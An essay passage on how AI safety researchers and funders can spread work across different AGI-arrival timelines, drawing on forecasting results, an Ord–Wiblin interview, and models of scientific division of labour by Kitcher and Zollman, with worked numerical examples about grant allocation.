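Considering the opposite can make people timid in a different way. According to *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, the technique may work because people who have two possibilities in mind split the difference between them. That helps if their first estimate was too extreme, but does harm if it was right. Suppose good evidence supports a leverage of 8 for a project that needs 5 to break even. If a researcher thinks of reasons why it might be only 1 and settles on the midpoint, she will write down 4.5 and wrongly reject the project.

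Trained forecasters can also score badly when something unlikely happens. In September 2011, the Good Judgment Project's volunteers forecast whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone, including at least one civilian, by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly how often such events had happened, and lowered their estimates as time passed. In December, a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. Mellers and colleagues report that trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 for untrained people working alone.

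One bad score doesn't show that a 20% forecast was wrong, since events with a 20% chance should happen a fifth of the time. A low forecast also doesn't justify doing nothing. The researcher's colleague puts early arrival at only 25%, and he should still build the tests.

A researcher or grant-maker can look for timidity by recording which decisions the checks reverse. The checks should lead to rejecting unusual plans somewhat more often than familiar ones, because estimates for unusual plans are rougher and so more likely to be far too high. But if a grant-maker has checked fifty applications and the checks have never led him to fund something he was inclined to reject, he is probably using them only to find reasons to say no.

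## How funders and research groups can avoid placing the same bet

A researcher can follow all seven steps correctly and still choose the same work as many others. Her marginal leverage depends on what other people will do, and they are making the same decision at the same time with the same information.

In the earlier example of 100 people and two scenarios, the best split was 56 people in A and 44 in B. Suppose a published count shows 70 in A and 30 in B. Each of the 70 can work out that she would add more by switching to B, but if they all switch, nobody will be left in A. Only 14 should move, and none of the 70 can tell from the count whether she is one of the 14.

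In principle, they could solve this without talking to one another if each switched with a probability of 20%. Between 50 and 62 people would then probably stay in A, which is close enough. But few people would choose their career at random, and random switching might move those who were most useful where they were. A better solution needs someone who can see the whole field and knows what its members are good at.

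### Specialising within a portfolio

Toby Ord suggested such a division of labour in 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026. Robert Wiblin asked whether people should each look for work that would be useful if AI arrived in any of 2030, 2035 or 2040, or should spread out across those dates. Ord thinks the answer is much closer to the second. A single researcher doesn't need to cover every plausible period, though a government may need policies for all of them.

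Toby Ord wants people who could build something large over eight years to do so, and people who are well placed to help now to keep helping. Ideally, a few others would check whether the field focuses too heavily on one timeline and redirect people whose options are about equally good. The summary published with his interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, describes the mistake as treating one horizon as certain and letting everyone else bet on it too. On this view, a researcher can reasonably spend her whole career preparing for AGI to arrive early, as long as somebody else is preparing for it to arrive late.

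The main reason to spread people across scenarios is that each extra person working on the same scenario adds less than the one before. Investors, by contrast, usually spread their money to reduce risk.

Some people would rather everyone chose work that helps on any timeline. Whether that is better depends on how much effect people give up by not specialising. Suppose a specialist achieves 10 units of effect if her scenario happens and none otherwise, while a generalist achieves 4 in either scenario. Two specialists, one per scenario, would achieve 10 units whichever scenario happens, and two generalists would achieve 8. But if each generalist could achieve 6, two of them would achieve 12.

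Delaney also thinks people with the same credences should specialise according to their position and career stage. In his view, work on an AI company's internal policies can matter even on very short timelines, and US government policy matters on nearly all timelines. Policy work in China and middle powers matters more on medium and long timelines, and people who are still building their careers are also well suited to focusing on those.

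Ord gave a similar reply to Greenblatt's case for focusing on short timelines. He agreed with nearly all of it but said the reasons don't apply to everyone. For example, someone with a 50% chance of reaching a senior government post on AI by 2035 may be right to keep pursuing it. Ord also thought Greenblatt was right to keep doing his own work.

Advice for the whole field can undo this specialisation. Ord was frustrated by people who said everyone should do only work that could pay off within about a year. Wiblin hadn't heard anyone go that far, and Ord suggested such people may only mean that too many others are working on slow projects. If so, they want a few people to switch, and advice that is right for those few would be harmful if everyone took it.

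Fear of regret can also lead too many people to place the same bet. Ord imagines finishing a book just as transformative AI arrives and feeling foolish for having written it. But if people prepare for AI to arrive in different periods, some will have prepared for the wrong one. A community that treats them as fools will push the next group towards whichever bet looks easiest to defend.

Projects for the same period can also depend on one another. Ord's example is the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's project to find a fundamentally different way to make AI safe, with stronger guarantees. Governments may be more willing to sign a treaty delaying superintelligence if a safer method is on its way. Otherwise, they might think they have to choose between dangerous AI and no advanced AI at all. Work on a treaty is therefore worth more if work on a safer method has already begun.

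Ord suggests listing the projects that people would wish somebody had started if the field turns out to have 10 or 15 years. Wiblin's candidate is an organisation that studies what governments should do when there is no work left for humans.

### What models of science suggest

In 1990, the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher studied a similar problem, asking how a scientific community should divide its members between rival methods when everyone agrees which is more promising. Suppose 20 chemists would have a 60% chance of success if they all used the better method. If ten switched to the worse one, the better method's chance might fall only to 58%, while the worse method might have a 25% chance. If the two succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.42 × 0.75, or about 69%.

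Kitcher pointed out that if chemists each chose the most promising method, they would all choose the same one, but if they wanted credit, they might spread out across methods to avoid sharing it. In 2003, Michael Strevens argued that giving nearly all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first can help scientists divide their labour well.

Competition for credit is unlikely to spread AI safety researchers across scenarios as well as it spreads chemists across methods. A chemist who succeeds with an unpopular method can show people the result, but a researcher who prepares for AI to arrive late gets little credit if it arrives early. Even if her scenario happens, the effect of her work will be hard to see. A funder who wants people to prepare for an unpopular scenario will therefore probably have to pay them for the preparation itself.

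Researchers have also modelled how communication affects unpopular approaches. In *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, Zollman (2007) found that a group of scientists can be more reliable when its members know less about one another's results. In the model, doctors choose between an old drug that works half the time and a new one, which is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor uses the drug she thinks is better, then updates her beliefs using her own results and those of the doctors she talks to.

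Doctors who stop using the new drug produce no more evidence about it. If they all share their results, one run of bad luck can lead everyone to give it up, even if it is the better drug. If they are arranged in a ring and share results only with their neighbors on either side, the bad results reach fewer of them, and somebody will probably keep testing the drug. Good results also spread more slowly this way, so the doctors take longer to learn which drug is better.

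*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the model with a wider range of settings. In Zollman's version, the new drug worked 50.1% of the time. With ten doctors who each treated 1,000 patients per round, the ring's advantage fell below 2% when the drug worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. It also shrank with more doctors or more patients.

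With 100 doctors and Zollman's other settings unchanged, the fully connected group found the better drug in 99.12% of runs, and the ring found it in every run. But the connected group took 20 rounds on average, while the ring took 1,977, or about 165 years if each round lasted a month.

Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that limiting communication helps only when learning is hard because there are few researchers, little data and hardly any difference between the options. Even then, they preferred other remedies, such as having some researchers stubbornly keep testing the less popular option, or requiring more data before anyone drops it. In the abstract of an earlier version, Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016) called reducing communication "a robustly poor recommendation". They were more cautious in the published paper, where they mentioned two experiments that found some evidence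 of an effect like Zollman's.

AI safety seems to meet the conditions for hard learning, since it is a small field with almost no data on leverage. But it may not have time for slow communication. The doctors also learn from every patient, whereas people who prepare for a scenario learn little about whether they chose the right one. I think the most useful lesson for funders is that an unpopular approach survives if some people keep working on it, which they can do while sharing their results with everyone. Zollman later found that a community needs a temporary variety of beliefs, and this held in all the models Rosenstock and colleagues discussed.

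### Counting effort by scenario

A funder that wants to correct a lopsided field has to know how it leans, which the existing counts by research method don't show.

Counting projects by scenario requires an agreed list of periods and a rule for assigning projects to them. The rule should probably use the date by which a project could help, not the date when the researcher expects AI to arrive, since the two can be years apart. tlevin argues that the most important decisions about AI have a distribution of dates, not one deadline, so the people classifying projects could divide each project's value across several periods. For example, they might assign 60% of a monitoring tool's value to the years before 2030, 30% to the early 2030s and 10% to later years.

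The count can use a random sample of projects. Two people who each spent 20 minutes on each of 100 grants would need about 67 hours in total. If half of all grants were aimed mainly at early arrival, the sample would usually show a share between 40% and 60%. That is too rough to tell a 56/44 split from a 50/50 one, but it would be enough to detect a field with 90% of its grants in one period.

The people classifying projects may disagree about what a project is for, especially if its author never considered the question, so they should work separately at first and publish how often they disagreed. They may also miss work outside the field, such as government planning for slow change. Even a perfect count doesn't show what the split should be, because that depends on credences, leverage and how quickly returns diminish.

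No AI safety funder seems to publish a count like this.

### Collecting judgements before discussion

Funders also need estimates of credence and leverage, and the way they collect these estimates can hide disagreement. If the most senior person in a meeting speaks first, the others may adjust their estimates before sharing them. To avoid this, each evaluator can write down both estimates before the discussion, revise them afterwards, and keep the originals alongside the revisions.

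Models of conformity give some support for this. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023) models people who prefer to act as their neighbours do, and finds that this generally makes the community worse at reaching an accurate consensus and can leave it permanently divided. But *Social structure and the effects of conformity* (Zollman, 2010) found that conformity makes people more reliable in some contexts. Evaluators should still talk to one another, since the forecasters in the Good Judgment Project did better in teams, but they should record their own views first.

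Estimates written separately still aren't independent if everyone has read the same essays. Suppose ten evaluators are equally accurate, and the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.5. The average of their estimates is then less accurate than the average of two independent ones. Adding an economist or a diplomat who learned about AI from other sources may help more than adding five more safety researchers.

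How a funder combines the estimates also matters. If three of five evaluators favour early arrival and two favour late arrival, a majority vote sends all the money to the early scenario. If each evaluator instead controls a fifth of the budget, the split is 60/40. Dividing the budget this way protects minority views, but it also funds those that are wrong.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has used a process that comes fairly close. Each evaluator separately estimates how the value of extra money to an organisation falls as the organisation receives more. This allows for disagreement and diminishing returns, but by organisation instead of by scenario.

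### Asking applicants what their work depends on

Grant applicants usually know more about their own projects than evaluators do. A funder could ask them when their project will first be useful and how much of its value would remain if AI arrived in 2029, 2034 or 2044. These questions take a few lines on a form, and the answers would make it much easier to count later how many projects depend on the same timeline.

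Many applicants will claim that their work is valuable at every date. Asking them to divide 100 points between the periods forces them to choose. The evaluator can then compare the points with the project's schedule. If an applicant gives 50 points to the years before 2029 but doesn't expect a usable result until 2030, at least one of the points and the schedule is wrong.

Applicants may also adjust their answers to suit the funder. Suppose a funder announces that it wants more work on late arrival, and only 20 of its 100 applicants are doing any. If 20 of the other 80 relabel their projects to match, half of the 40 applications for late arrival will really be for something else. The funder could avoid saying which periods it thinks need more work, but then people who could do that work might not apply. It would probably do better to announce the gap and ask for specific kinds of work that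 are harder to fake, such as training treaty inspectors.

AI safety funders don't appear to have published a question of this kind or any results from one.

### Funding what the field lacks

With a count and some estimates, a funder can judge each grant by what it would add to the work already under way. Suppose 90 people are working on A and 10 on B, with the same logarithmic returns as before. One more person in B would add about 6.4 times as much as one more in A. If the funder can pay for another 100 people, the totals would be as follows:

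| Where the new people go | People in A | People in B | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to A | 190 | 10 | 7.17 |
| All to B | 90 | 110 | 8.28 |
| 21 to A and 79 to B | 111 | 89 | 8.32 |

Sending everyone to A loses 14% of the best possible value, while sending everyone to B loses less than 1%. The funder doesn't need precise estimates here, because moving in the right direction brings most of the benefit.

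A funder needs to know what other funders are about to do. If three funders each see that B is 20 people short and each pay for 20, B will get 60. They could avoid this by sharing lists of likely grants before deciding, or by agreeing that one of them will fund B.

Some funders already look for projects that nobody has proposed. This could correct an imbalance or add to one, depending on where the rest of the field's money goes. No AI safety funder seems to have published a method for comparing grants with how the field's funding is currently distributed across scenarios.

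### Objections to coordinating

Coordination takes time that people could spend on safety research. A half-hour survey of the field's roughly 1,100 full-time workers would take 550 hours, only about a third of one person's working year. Negotiating over who should do what could take much longer, and waiting for every funder to agree could delay urgent grants. If the field is already split 75/25 between A and B, moving to the best split would gain only about 2%. A rough count every year or two is therefore easier to justify than a committee that approves every project.

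A more serious objection is that one large funder may impose its mistakes on everyone. Coefficient Giving provides most of the field's money, so its view of the right balance could largely become the field's.

Suppose one funder controls all 100 people in the original example and thinks B is worth 0.1, when it is really worth 0.8. The funder will put about 92 people in A and 8 in B, and lose about 11% of the best possible value, compared with 35% when everyone chooses A. With these returns, a coordinator can misjudge B's value by a factor of eight and still lose less value than people who all choose A, as long as it leaves some people in each scenario. But if B needs at least 60 people to achieve anything, the 8 people there are wasted.

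The funder may also have missed a scenario. If a third scenario, C, isn't on its list, nobody will measure how neglected C is, and an applicant who wants to work on it will have no category to apply under. Independent donors help protect against this, particularly if they don't copy the large funder's list. The large funder can also give part of its budget to people who disagree with it and let them make grants without its approval.

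Deliberate diversity can also lead funders to support weak projects. If a funder reserves 20% of its money for work that prepares for advanced AI arriving late, and receives good applications for only half of that money, it will be tempted to fund bad ones. Failure in this work is also easy to excuse, because researchers who have produced nothing after four years can always say that their work isn't needed yet.

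The calculation that supports diversity also implies a minimum standard for projects in B. With 90 people in A and 10 in B, a project in B is a better choice than a typical project in A if it would achieve at least 16% as much as a typical project in B. That threshold rises as more people join B, reaching 100% at the best split. So a funder should reserve money for a scenario rather than a particular project, and carry the money over if no project is good enough. It can judge a slow project by milestones, such as whether the first group of inspectors has finished training, and give the money to another team preparing for the same scenario if the project keeps missing them.
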